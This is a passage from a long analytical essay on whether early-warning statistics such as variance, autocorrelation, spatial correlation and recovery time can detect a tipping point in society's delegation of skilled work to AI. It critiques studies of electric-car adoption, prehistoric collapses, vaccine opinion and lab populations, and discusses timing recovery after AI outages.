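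The absence of failures among the 27 social science papers is weaker evidence than it seems. If such papers failed at the overall rate, a group of 27 would still contain no failures about 39 per cent of the time. The review's categories also make it hard for a paper to count as a failure, because a paper that tries several statistics is classed as mixed if only some of them work. By that rule, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, the study of stock market crashes, would be mixed, since variance rose before the crashes but autocorrelation did not.

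Dakos and colleagues advise caution about the success rate. Most of the studies examined transitions the researchers already knew about, and positive results are easier to publish. Researchers also had many statistics to choose from. The review lists 65, 44 of which appear in only one paper, and the least-used ones tended to succeed. Someone who designs a statistic after seeing a collapse can usually come up with one that rose beforehand.

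Publication bias alone probably doesn't explain the result. Published successes outnumber published failures by about 20 to 1, so if the statistics failed as often as they succeeded, a success would have to be about 20 times as likely to be published as a failure. Hindsight is the more serious problem, because it can mislead even researchers who publish all their results.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

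In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction that depended on an expert witness's calculation that a random person had a less than 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts had treated this figure as the chance that the accused was innocent. But among millions of people, more than one may match a description, and the calculation does not show which of them is guilty.

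Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that tests on historical transitions are prone to a similar mistake. Chance alone can tip a stable system. This may be very rare, but researchers who choose records because they contain a sudden change will include such cases.

One study simulated populations that could either persist or die out, and kept conditions constant so that no fold was approaching. In 266 runs, the population died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. Under constant conditions, a population reaches the threshold for extinction only through a quick run of bad luck, during which successive readings lie far from the average. If that run fills much of the moving window used to calculate the two statistics, both rise even though the population's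 underlying stability hasn't changed.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations does not make the warnings correct. At the moment of the forecast, they say, the population was still unlikely to collapse because the pull back to its stable state remained strong.

Studying only collapses can make a warning seem more reliable than it is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 claims offices lose their unaided skill by chance, and both statistics rise beforehand in 12 of them. The statistics also rise in 196 of the 980 offices that kept their skill. A researcher who studies only the 20 collapses will report a success rate of 60 per cent. But an office that shows the warning has only about a 6 per cent chance of collapse, because 12 of the 208 offices with a warning collapsed.

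An analyst could remove the bias by cutting the final streak of bad luck from the data, but would need to know where the valley bottom was, and a real approach to a fold would move it. In the simulations, fitting a model of an approaching fold worked better and gave no false alarms in any of the 266 runs. Experiments with replicates avoid the fallacy because the experimenter also sees the populations that survive. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), the same researchers accept that purely random transitions may never be detectable, and ask analysts to consider every process that could have produced the data.

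### Used electric cars in Britain

The past case most like delegation to AI is the recent move from petrol and diesel cars to electric ones, in which buyers chose between an established technology and a newer one that was getting cheaper. Boulton and colleagues used data from Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website, on how many people viewed each advert every day from the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94 per cent of the adverts were for used cars. They tracked the share of views that went to electric cars to find out whether the dominance of petrol and diesel was losing stability. They call the statistics that would show this loss "early opportunity signals" because they would welcome the change.

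Attention to adverts has an advantage over skill as a measure because it recovers quickly. The early spikes of interest faded within days, so a two-year window of daily readings contains far more than the 74 recovery times needed to detect a doubling. No record of delegation covers nearly that many.

When the researchers applied the usual procedure with a window of this length, autocorrelation rose (Kendall's tau = 0.758, p = 0.016), as did variance (tau = 0.885, p < 0.001). Both still rose when the researchers changed the widths of the window and the smoother.

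They also timed recoveries directly. Interest in electric cars jumped five times:

1. in February 2020, when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars from 2035;
2. in November 2020, when it brought the ban forward to 2030;
3. in September 2021, when drivers feared a fuel shortage and bought in panic;
4. in March 2022, when fuel prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine;
5. in June 2022, when they jumped again.

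Return time was measured as the number of days the share of views took to fall three quarters of the way back after each spike. It lengthened with every spike after the second, and by the fifth it was more than six times as long.

Hardly any other social study has measured recovery so directly, but there are reasons to doubt the result. Four return times would fall in rising order by chance once in 24 times. The spikes also had different causes. A government announcement is over in a day, whereas a high petrol price lasts for weeks. After the fifth spike began on 8 June 2022, British petrol prices kept climbing until early July, so people may have kept looking at electric cars because the shock had not ended. Similarly, a claims office that loses one assessor a week for a month will seem slower to recover than one that loses four on the same day. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring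 each return relative to its own spike allows for differences between events, but this method adjusts for the size of a shock and not its duration.

The spikes also make the two statistics harder to interpret. The number of windows in the study implies a record of 2,015 days, which is too short for three non-overlapping two-year windows. The first window, covering 2018 and 2019, contains none of the five spikes and the last contains three, which alone would have raised the variance. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the spikes pushed both statistics up, but report significant rises even after filtering the spikes out with a smoother.

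When they divided the adverts into £5,000 price bands, most of the trends were no longer significant, especially those in autocorrelation. They looked more closely at cars priced at £10,000 to £15,000, £15,000 to £20,000, and all those under £35,000, because interest in these groups seemed to have tipped from about December 2022. Boettiger and Hastings warn against choosing series by their outcome in this way. Changes in supply and price could also explain much of the upturn. From March 2023, many electric cars that drivers had leased new in 2020 came up for resale, and prices fell. With more and cheaper electric cars on the site, people would view more of them even if their preferences had not changed.

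### What the referees objected to

In the referees' reports, which the journal published with the replies, Lennart Baumgärtner complained that Boulton and colleagues had not defined a tipping point, and that it was unclear how one would differ from the usual S-shaped growth of a new technology. They replied that a tipping point is the point at which one more adopter sets off adoption by most of the remaining population.

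This definition fits the statistics badly because it describes a ball going over the ridge, which can happen while the valley is still deep. In Brock and Durlauf's model with the stronger imitation, a society can rest at 7 per cent delegation while the ridge lies at 50 per cent. A campaign that persuaded 60 per cent of people to delegate at once would tip this society without any slowing down beforehand.

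Baumgärtner also noted that the return times had no error bars, that a single spike affects every window containing it, and that shuffling the readings removes the correlation between successive ones. Boulton and colleagues conceded that they could not judge the significance of five return times, and added a caveat that the spikes violate the assumption of random noise. They defended the shuffling as a way to show which trends could arise by chance. But shuffled readings lack the original correlation and so understate how often such trends arise by chance, which means the true p-value for autocorrelation is probably higher than 0.016.

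Grimalda, the other referee, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch from so few episodes. He also questioned whether the market had two stable states, since supply and demand might balance at any mixture of electric and petrol cars. The researchers replied that several feedbacks favour one dominant technology. For example, batteries get cheaper as factories make more of them, and a larger charging network attracts more drivers. They also pointed to Norway, where electric cars already dominate new sales. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* also cites Norway, but lists opposing feedbacks in Britain, including lobbying by companies that benefit from delay. Norway is weaker evidence for two stable states because its drivers switched under generous tax exemptions, which could explain the speed of the change on their own.

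Grimalda argued that expectations can force a market to change overnight, and the researchers conceded in response that a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars might leave no signal to detect. He also wondered whether they had picked the spikes selectively, since other rises in petrol prices had no visible effect. They replied that a spike had to be at least two standard deviations above the trend, but the threshold in the published paper is three. There may be an innocent reason for the change, but a threshold that changes during a study is hard to trust because the researchers already know which events each choice would include.

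After these exchanges, they changed their claim that some price ranges had passed a tipping point to say that the ranges may have passed one. The University of Exeter, where all three work, was less cautious and told the public that longer spikes were a strong signal that drivers were becoming more receptive to electric cars.

### What happened after July 2023

The study's forecast can only be tested on data that the researchers had not seen. The paper appeared in March 2025, almost two years after its data series ends. For the later period, Boulton and colleagues report only the electric share of new cars, which rose from 16.5 per cent in 2023 to over 18 per cent in 2024, and the number of electric cars on the road. The daily views since July 2023 would be the proper test, but they belong to Auto Trader and are not public.

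Sales figures can't settle the matter yet. According to the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a British trade body, electric cars made up about 1.6 per cent of used-car sales in 2023 and about 2.5 per cent in 2024. Their share grew quickly but was still far from dominant. However, the supply of used electric cars depends on how many were previously bought new. According to the paper, electric cars were 5 per cent of all cars in use in 2023, so their share of used sales could not have gone far above that, whatever the demand.

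It is also unclear what would count as a failed forecast. The researchers predicted neither a date nor a level, and continued growth would be consistent with either smooth adoption or tipping. As with AI prices, a more informative test would be whether the share of views stayed high after petrol became cheap or used electric cars became expensive again.

### New cars in Europe, China and the US

Three members of the same group also contributed to *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which examined petrol and diesel cars' share of new-car sales up to the start of 2020, when it began to fall sharply in Europe and China. Before the fall, the share's variance and autocorrelation rose strongly in China and in the combined figures for Germany, France and the UK. The US had no consistent signal, and no sharp fall followed.

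The US comparison is valuable because the statistics could have raised a false alarm there and did not. But three markets provide only weak evidence, since signals appearing in two of them at random would land on the right two one time in three. The records are also short. Each window held 66 readings, half the series. By the formula for comparing separate windows, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 would be detected only about 42 per cent of the time with that many readings.

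Timing is another difficulty. The researchers ended the series at the start of 2020 because the decline began then, which also kept the pandemic out of the data. But stricter EU limits on the average emissions of new cars took effect that January, giving manufacturers a reason to push electric models. This sudden policy change could have caused the European decline even if the petrol market had lost no stability.

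Mercure and colleagues also rely on a simulation in which electric cars dominate Europe and China by 2050 without new policies. This is a forecast of adoption, but the Bass model, which has only one stable state, also ends with everyone adopting. They say the tipping point has occurred or lies within the next few years. The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* goes further and calls the shift irreversible.

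Later events are consistent with the study but don't show which explanation is correct. The International Energy Agency expects electric cars to make up 30 per cent of new cars sold worldwide in 2026, according to newmobility.news, which sees little reason to expect the US to reach a tipping point soon.

### Ancient settlements and vaccine sentiment

In 2016 Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan studied nine regions of Neolithic Europe where populations grew quickly after farming arrived, then later collapsed. They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In seven of the nine regions, both variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse. If each region had a 50 per cent chance of showing both rises, seven or more would do so about 9 per cent of the time.

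The radiocarbon measure has some independent support. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that it agrees with the proportion of young people buried in cemeteries, which is higher in growing populations. But each date is uncertain by decades or more, so one year's building or burial is spread across neighbouring years, which raises the series' autocorrelation. Downey and his co-authors ran simulations and judged such errors unlikely to explain the result. Population growth can also raise variance without any loss of stability. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* estimates that farming sites had two to eight times the population of foragers' sites. If a population quadruples and its fluctuations grow in proportion, their variance increases sixteenfold unless the analyst corrects for population size.

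Marten Scheffer and co-authors had more precise dates for their 2021 study of Pueblo societies in what is now the southwestern US. Tree rings show the exact year builders felled a timber, so the researchers could track building activity year by year over several centuries. They found that slowing down preceded repeated transformations. The researchers think internal problems, which in some periods included growing violence and inequality, gradually made the societies vulnerable to shocks such as droughts. The recurring pattern is better evidence than a single collapse, but the researchers still knew when each period had ended.

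Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, compared two transformations in that region at about the same time. Mesa Verde's was more severe, while the Zuni area reorganised with less disruption. The variance of settlement size rose before both, but the variance of social institutions rose only before Mesa Verde's. This suggests that warning of a collapse may require measuring how institutions are coping as well as where people live. Two cases can't establish this, but it would be worth checking in studies of delegation, where counting the firms that use AI is much easier than measuring how well institutions work.

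The study closest to present-day opinion looked at a case in which no collapse occurred. In 2017, Demetri Pananos and colleagues examined tweets and Google searches about measles before and after an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. They found critical slowing down starting a few years before the outbreak. Attitudes became more stable again afterward, which the researchers attribute to the public's response. Their model of infection and opinion produces the same pattern.

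This study could be counted as a success or a failure, because the slowing may have been a real sign that the population was drifting towards widespread vaccine refusal until a scare stopped it, or it may equally have been a false alarm. Delegation to AI could produce the same ambiguity, for instance if a serious AI failure led insurers to train assessors again just as their recovery times were getting longer.

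### Horses, telephone operators and other older cases

Older cases of one technology replacing another would make useful tests because their outcomes are known. The studies of electric cars cite the replacement of horses by cars as a precedent for tipping. Boulton and colleagues note that this replacement took about a decade, after some twenty years in which several technologies competed, but they don't calculate variance or autocorrelation for it.

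Another substitution stalled in the same period. Electric, steam and petrol cars shared the market around 1900, but electric cars then lost out to petrol cars. A study of petrol cars alone would not show whether the statistics had also risen for electric cars.

Telephone exchanges are a closer parallel to delegation, because a machine took over work that skilled people had done. AT&T began replacing its operators with automatic switches around 1920 and took more than half a century to finish. Each exchange changed over in a single night, so one city's record would show a sudden jump, while the national record shows a slow rise. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have collected the changeover dates for many US cities, but they were studying what happened to the operators and their jobs, not looking for critical slowing down.

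Records of one technology replacing another are usually yearly, so they contain few data points. Sixty years of readings can be split into two 30-year windows, and comparing them would detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 about one time in four. A single past substitution would therefore be weak evidence whether or not it showed a warning, and a useful test would have to pool many of them.

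### How to test the method fairly

A fair test would start with a list of substitutions, drawn up by someone who had not calculated any statistics for them. The list should include substitutions that tipped, some that proceeded smoothly and some that stalled. Jäger and Füllsack's work on systems that always raise false alarms is a good reason to include growing markets that never tipped.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance which quantity to track, how to detrend it, how long a window to use and how strong a trend counts as an alarm. Every record should stop at the same stage, such as when the new technology reaches 5 per cent of sales. Otherwise they would have to decide where each transition began, and could include or leave out the final run of bad luck that skewed the simulated tests.

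With the settings fixed, the researchers would count the alarms in both groups. Boettiger and Hastings recommend using an ROC curve, which plots the share of transitions detected against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. A ministry that fears missing a collapse can then choose a different threshold from one that fears imposing a needless ban. A statistic with no predictive value gives a straight diagonal line, because the two shares are equal at every threshold.

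The number of cases needed to distinguish a statistic from guesswork depends on how well it performs. If it detects 25 per cent of transitions with 5 per cent false alarms, as variance did for Boettiger and Hastings' simulated population, researchers would need about 36 transitions and 36 cases without one for an 80 per cent chance of success. If it detects 92 per cent with 80 per cent false alarms, as one classifier did on the lakes, they would need about 100 of each. Even taken together, the social studies described here fall well short of 36 of each, and only the US car market clearly served as a case without a transition.

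Stalled cases would be the hardest to find, because companies keep good records of products that sell but few people record the daily sales of one that fails. O'Brien and colleagues had an easier task with lakes, which ecologists sample every month whether or not anything happens to them. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends comparing replicate systems where possible and treating warnings as hypotheses to investigate.

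Researchers could avoid missing records by starting now. They could enrol a few hundred firms, publish their settings, test the staff's unaided skill every month and wait to see which firms lose it. Because the firms would join before anyone knew the outcome, the sample would include firms that kept their skill.

Even a good result on cars or telephones might not apply to AI. A driver who returns to petrol after five years with an electric car can still drive, so the car market lacks the feedback in which lost skill leads to more dependence. Telephone operators lost their occupation, but callers could dial for themselves, and hardly anyone needed the old skill again. By contrast, an insurer that delegates its claims to AI may need its human assessors back if the AI fails.

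## Comparing many places or firms instead of waiting for a long series

A claims office that recovers in four months would need about 25 years of tests per window before an analyst could reliably detect a doubling of its recovery time. A hundred such offices together accumulate 25 years of operation every three months, so an analyst might compare many units at once instead of following one for decades. Lei Dai, a physicist who tried this with yeast, told MIT News that such data are easier to get because "you could just go out and do a survey". A ministry could survey insurers in the same way.

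### Why neighbours grow more alike

Imagine a long row of claims offices, each of which lends staff to the offices on either side. Let yᵢ be the distance of office i from its usual level of skill, k its recovery rate, and c the rate at which lending evens out the difference between two neighbours. Then

dyᵢ/dt = −k·yᵢ + c(yᵢ₋₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) + random shocks

When k is large, an office that loses three assessors trains replacements before its neighbours have lent it much help. When k is small, the shortage lasts long enough to spread along the row, so neighbouring offices become more alike.

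In this model, the correlation between neighbours is a number λ below 1 that satisfies

λ + 1/λ = 2 + k/c

The correlation between offices two places apart is λ², and so on. If an office permanently loses its skill, its neighbour's shortfall is also λ times as large, and the next office's is λ² times as large. The shortfall shrinks to 37 per cent over a distance of 1/ln(1/λ), called the recovery length, which is the spatial counterpart of the recovery time.

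An analyst with data from N units at one moment can calculate two further statistics, both of which Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, include in their guide to spatial data. Spatial variance measures how much the units differ:

spatial variance = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/N

where x̄ is the average over all units. Spatial correlation, usually measured by Moran's I, shows whether neighbours differ from the average in the same direction:

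I = (N/W) · Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Moran's I is close to 0 when the units are arranged at random.

The table gives the solution for the row of offices with c = 0.5 and the same recovery rates as the first table for the fold. Variances are relative to their values at k = 2.

| Recovery rate (k) | Correlation between neighbours | Recovery length, in offices | Spatial variance, connected | Spatial variance, unconnected |
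|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 10 |

When neighbours are connected, the correlation between them becomes a useful warning, but variance becomes a weaker one because neighbours absorb part of each other's losses. The recovery length grows less than threefold while the recovery time grows tenfold.

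Two surveys of 195 offices each could detect a rise in λ from 0.5 to 0.7, which would take 15 years with a fortnightly series. The earlier sample sizes still apply if correlations between offices fall off as λ, λ² and so on, as they do in a simple time series.

### Yeast in a row

In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013) tested these ideas on the yeast that had already shown slowing down in separate cultures, this time linking the cultures by moving some cells between neighbours. Two indicators based on fluctuations rose before the populations collapsed, but by less than in isolated populations. The researchers suggest that exchange between neighbours evened out local variation, as in the row of offices.

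They also placed yeast next to a region with worse conditions and measured the distance from the boundary at which the population returned to its normal density. This distance, the recovery length, increased substantially before collapse, and they think it could be a better warning than the fluctuations. It also suits a survey because the boundary is a lasting disturbance, so researchers don't have to wait for a shock. To study delegation, a researcher might find a town where the main employer had dismissed all its assessors and test how far from the town other firms' staff were still less skilled than usual.

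Measuring recovery beside a collapsed region can also reveal a danger that small fluctuations don't show. In the earlier two-valley equation, dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, the upper state of an isolated unit survives until φ falls to about −0.385. If many such units are joined into a continuous strip, a region that has already collapsed starts to expand as soon as φ drops below zero, when healthy units still have a recovery rate of about 2. As φ falls towards zero, the recovery length beside the collapsed region grows without limit, although small shocks elsewhere fade almost as fast as before. The expansion can stall if the units are separate and only weakly connected. If delegation works like this, one trade that had lost its skills could cause neighbouring trades to lose theirs long before any of them was close to its own fold.

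### Opinions that spread through a network

Neighbours can be defined by social contact instead of distance. Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, simulated a town of 40,000 people with about 30 contacts each. Every week, each person compares opinions on vaccination with one contact. If they disagree, the person may switch, depending on how risky the vaccine seems, how many contacts are ill and how strong the pressure to conform is. At the same time, a disease like measles spreads among those without immunity.

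As the perceived risk of the vaccine rose, majority opinion turned against it, and vaccine coverage collapsed at a higher level of perceived risk. Opinion always turned first because vaccinated people who change their minds remain vaccinated. Skill in a claims office declines with a similar delay, since assessors stay competent for a while after their managers stop caring about competence.

Most of the spatial statistics changed before opinion turned. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing about a person reduces uncertainty about another, gave the earliest warning at 45 per cent of the tested strengths of social pressure. The number of links between people who disagree gave the earliest warning at 32 per cent of them, sometimes tied with another statistic. Moran's I did less well.

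The count of disagreeing links is a doubtful sign of lost stability, because it depends on how many people hold each opinion. If opinions were scattered at random, the share of links between people who disagree would be 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who oppose vaccination. That is 9.5 per cent when p is 5 per cent and 32 per cent when p is 20 per cent. The share of disagreeing links peaks when opinion is evenly split, which is where Phillips and his co-authors placed the tipping point, so part of the rise would have happened without any loss of stability.

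Phillips and colleagues also checked whether the spatial statistics gave earlier warning than plain counts, such as the number of people in favour of vaccination. They conclude that the statistics did so in a clear majority of cases, but this is true only if ties count as wins. When they compared the best spatial statistic with the best plain count, the two tied in 63.6 per cent of cases, the spatial statistic came first in 13.7 per cent, and the plain count came first in 22.7 per cent. The tests also used averages of 15 to 20 simulated towns, which can't be done for a real town because it has only one history.

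Stronger pressure to conform shortened the warning. If it does the same for delegation, the societies most able to tip would have the shortest warning, because in Brock and Durlauf's model only strong imitation creates two stable states.

### Who an insurer's neighbours are

For a claims office, a neighbour could be any organisation through which a loss of skill can spread. Trading partners such as garages count if adapting to one insurer's software makes them harder for another insurer's assessors to deal with. Adjacent occupations also count, because a motor assessor can retrain as a property assessor, which lets one trade draw staff from the other until both run short. An analyst could also replace the weights of 0 and 1 with the share of staff that each firm hires from each other firm.

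A shared software supplier is a different kind of link. If the supplier cuts its price, all its customers delegate more in the same month, and they look alike even though none has influenced another. The supplier connects them in the model's sense only if one customer's choices affect the others, for instance because that customer's claims help train the system they all use. An analyst has to choose the network before seeing the results, because someone who tries six definitions of a neighbour will often find a rising correlation in one of them.

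Kéfi and colleagues warn that changes in the connections can also cause false alarms. In the row of offices, the correlation depends only on k/c. If offices started to lend staff ten times as readily, it would rise from 0.17 to 0.54, the same increase as when recovery becomes ten times slower. If the shocks stayed the same, the spatial variance would distinguish the two cases, because it would fall by more than half with the readier lending and rise 4.3-fold with the slower recovery.

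Public data already allow some comparisons. The Census Bureau breaks down its business survey by state, sector, firm size and large metropolitan area. Anthropic's Economic Index reports how people use Claude by country, US state and type of task. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude, so it measures delegation more closely than a count of firms that use AI. But it covers only Anthropic's products, so a state where a competitor is more popular may appear to delegate little.

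There are also few states to compare. The 48 contiguous states share roughly a hundred borders, so chance would typically move Moran's I by about 0.1 in each survey. It would have to rise by about 0.33 between two surveys for us to detect the change reliably. Counties or individual firms would give far more units, but a firm's answer is usually yes or no. The variance of such answers depends only on the share of firms that say yes. Shuffling the answers doesn't change that variance, so the usual comparison with shuffled data can't show whether the variance is abnormal. To avoid this problem, Kéfi and her co-authors average small blocks of neighbouring cells, 25 at a time in their example, before comparing the variance with that of shuffled data. Even then, in their simulation of vegetation that was either present or absent, the variance fell just before the collapse.

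### Staggered starts

A more common false alarm can occur even when the units are unconnected. Suppose every region follows the same smooth S-curve of AI adoption, with no tipping point, but some start earlier. If the starting dates are close, the gap in adoption between two regions is roughly the difference in their dates multiplied by the slope of the curve. On the usual logistic curve, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of firms that have adopted.

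When the average share rises from 5 to 20 per cent, p(1 − p) rises from 0.0475 to 0.16, a factor of 3.4. The variance between regions is proportional to the square of this slope, so it grows by a factor of (0.16/0.0475)² ≈ 11.

For example, suppose the odds of adoption grow at a continuous rate of 60 per cent a year and regions' starting dates have a standard deviation of six months. The standard deviation of adoption between regions then grows from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points in about two years and seven months. An analyst who expected spatial variance to rise before a fold would take this as a strong warning, even though nothing in the country was about to tip.

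Spatial correlation can rise as well. Suppose the start times of neighbouring regions have a correlation of 0.5, and the survey reaches 400 firms in each region. Sampling error obscures the small early differences between regions more than the larger later ones, so the measured correlation rises from about 0.32 to 0.43.

An analyst can remove this false alarm by replacing each share p with its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On a logistic curve the log odds rise in a straight line, so regions with staggered starts stay the same distance apart. If the variance of the log odds also grows, staggered starts can't fully explain it, but differences in adoption speed would also make it grow.

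Rising differences may also mean that a shift has already begun. Ratajczak and colleagues (2017) note that in simulations, patches of an ecosystem differ more from each other during a transition, so higher spatial variance might mark the start of a slow transition. They also suggest that the most susceptible patches can warn of what may soon happen to others. A regulator could use that without calculating any statistic. It could find the insurers that can no longer settle claims without AI and look for others that resemble them.

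### Fifty states that are worth two

The hundred offices that collected 25 years of experience in three months were assumed to have independent shocks. AI makes this unlikely, since a new model reaches every state on the same day. If each pair of N units has shocks with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent units. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or about two. Adding more states hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

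Pooled estimates of variance or autocorrelation are affected somewhat less. For normally distributed shocks, errors in these estimates have a correlation of about ρ² between states, so the 50 states provide as much information as nearly four independent ones. A table showing rising autocorrelation in all 50 states would still look like much stronger evidence than it was.

Subtracting each month's national average from every state's figures restores most of the lost information, provided that the common shocks affect all states equally. The 50 differences that remain are nearly independent. But the subtraction also removes every movement that the states share. If all of them became slower to recover from nationwide shocks, the analyst would lose the only direct evidence of it. Moran's I has the same limitation because its formula also subtracts the average.

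### Ranking firms, and what a ranking would miss

Comparison is most useful for finding out which kinds of firm are fragile. Ranking two individual offices by their fluctuations would still take decades of data, but groups can be compared much sooner. A regulator could follow a hundred insurers that delegate most of their claims and a hundred that delegate few, and test their staff without AI every month for two years. If the recovery time is four months, each group's combined records would span 600 recovery times, compared with the 74 needed to detect a doubling. Short records make autocorrelation look lower than it is, so the regulator should use records of equal length for both groups and subtract each group's monthly average.

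If the heavy delegators recovered more slowly, the regulator would know where to require practice without AI, whether or not a fold exists. The ranking alone would not show that delegation caused the slower recovery, because insurers that already had trouble keeping staff may have been the most eager to delegate. Tests from before the insurers adopted AI would help to distinguish between these explanations.

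A broad comparison could also provide evidence for two stable states. Dakos and colleagues describe how analysts use readings from many places to infer stable states from the conditions in which systems most often settle. If similar insurers with the same AI at the same price clustered at high and low levels of unaided skill, with few in between, two stable states would be a plausible explanation. Smooth adoption can also produce two clusters if firms start at widely different times, because each firm passes quickly through the steep middle of its curve. The regulator would have to check whether firms in the high-skill group stayed there for years or had only started later.

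All of these comparisons depend on units that differ. Some of the yeast cultures faced harsher conditions than others, and the experimenters could see what happened to them. If most of the world's insurers rely on the same three or four AI models, an improvement in those models pushes them all toward more delegation at once. Differences in law, wages and training would still make some countries more vulnerable, and the first to lose its assessors might serve as a warning to the rest. But if the improvement carried nearly all countries past their thresholds within a year or two, the ranking would show which one was likely to cross first, and the others would have very little time to use that information.

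## What recovery after AI and cloud outages can show

When an AI service used by thousands of firms goes down, the shock to all of them starts at a known minute. Ordinary records usually lack such a well-defined disturbance, so analysts must infer the speed of recovery from years of small fluctuations. After an outage, they can time the recovery directly.

### Timing a recovery

Suppose an outage cuts the number of claims that an office settles per hour by 60 per cent, and three hours later the shortfall is down to 10 per cent (the figures are invented). If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to its size, then 10 = 60·e^(−3k), and the recovery rate is

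k = ln(60/10)/3 = ln(6)/3 ≈ 0.60 per hour

If the same improvement takes six hours after a similar outage a few years later, the rate is ln(6)/6 ≈ 0.30 per hour, so the office recovers half as fast as before. An analyst who saw the rate fall over several outages would have direct evidence of slowing.

Two readings give a poor estimate of the recovery rate, though. In the three-hour recovery, the rate would be 0.83 if the final shortfall was really 5 per cent, and 0.46 if it was 15 per cent. If the office normally settles 5 per cent fewer claims on that day of the week, its output started 55 points below normal for that day and ended 5 points below, which gives a rate of 0.80. It is safer to take a reading every quarter of an hour, plot the logarithm of the shortfall against time and fit a straight line, whose slope is −k.

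The formula also holds only for small disturbances, and losing 60 per cent of output is a large one. In the fold equation, a system that a shock has pushed halfway to the ridge starts to recover at only half the rate k. Slow recovery from a larger outage can therefore look like a loss of stability. The analyst should compare outages of similar size, or use only the last part of each recovery.

Large disturbances can reveal things that small ones don't. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports tests on yeast at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, with seven replicates each. The populations were dying out under these harsh conditions, but they lingered at a density of about 39,000 cells per microlitre. Recovery from disturbances slowed as the dilution factor fell and conditions became milder. The method predicts that if conditions improve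 further, the population will jump to that density or higher. An industry that had already lost its skills might learn something similar from a burst of training. Skill would still fade afterwards, but it would linger near the level where a skilled state was about to reappear.

### Recovery in a flask and in a pandemic

An early test of the direct method used cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis. Very strong light harms them, but a dense population shades its own cells. A population below a threshold density cannot shade itself enough and dies out (*Network resilience*, 2020).

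Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, pushed a population of light-stressed cyanobacteria towards its tipping point, disturbed it slightly along the way and compared the recoveries. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly nearer the tipping point. Autocorrelation in its ordinary fluctuations, an indirect measure of slowing recovery, rose as well. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), the slowing roughly followed a power law, and the population finally collapsed. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* later found that light-stressed cyanobacteria do not recover along the path by which they declined, which supports the claim that they have two stable states.

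Veraart and colleagues think random shocks make it impossible to predict when a population will collapse. They suggest using recovery rates to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022), in *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*, measured how quickly countries recovered from COVID-19 waves. They treated each wave as a shock and fitted an exponential decline to daily cases and deaths per head after the peak. Across more than 170 countries, the rates of decline in cases ranged from 0.16 to 0.0041 per day, or recovery times of about six days to eight months.

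Countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted" brought cases down faster (a rank correlation of 0.43 among 77 countries). So did countries whose governments tightened restrictions sharply when a wave began (0.47 among 167). Confidence in the government did not correlate significantly with the recovery rate. A model that combined trust, tightening and the number of hospital beds explained about 41 per cent of the variation in recovery rates for cases.

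This ranking does not show that any country was close to a tipping point. The shocks also differed. Countries whose cases peaked later recovered more slowly, and when Lenton and colleagues added the date of the peak to their model for cases, it replaced government tightening as an explanation. They were also partly measuring deliberate responses, such as lockdowns. An insurer's recovery from an AI outage will likewise depend partly on decisions, such as whether a manager calls in extra staff or sends everyone home.

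### Repair, return and fallback

An AI outage sets off three recoveries. The provider's engineers repair the service, people do the work without AI in the meantime, and users return to the service once it is repaired.

| Recovery | Starts when | Ends when | What a fast recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | the service fails | the service works again | the provider has good engineers |
| Return | the service works again | people use AI as much as before | delegation is a stable state |
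| Fallback | the service fails | output without AI stops improving | staff can organise the work without AI |

A graph of an office's output doesn't show why it recovered. In the invented example, the shortfall may have shrunk to 10 per cent because the assessors got used to working by hand, or because the AI came back after two hours and they handed the claims back to it. An AI company could present the quick recovery as proof of resilience, while someone who shares the fears of Kulveit and colleagues would see an office that can't give up AI even for an afternoon.

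The equations of Park and colleagues show how different the two readings are. With their simulation settings and an AI capability of 0.85, dependent people return to AI about twelve times as fast as skilled people who try AI give it up. Dependent people also return faster as AI improves, so recoveries that get quicker every year could be a sign of deepening dependence.

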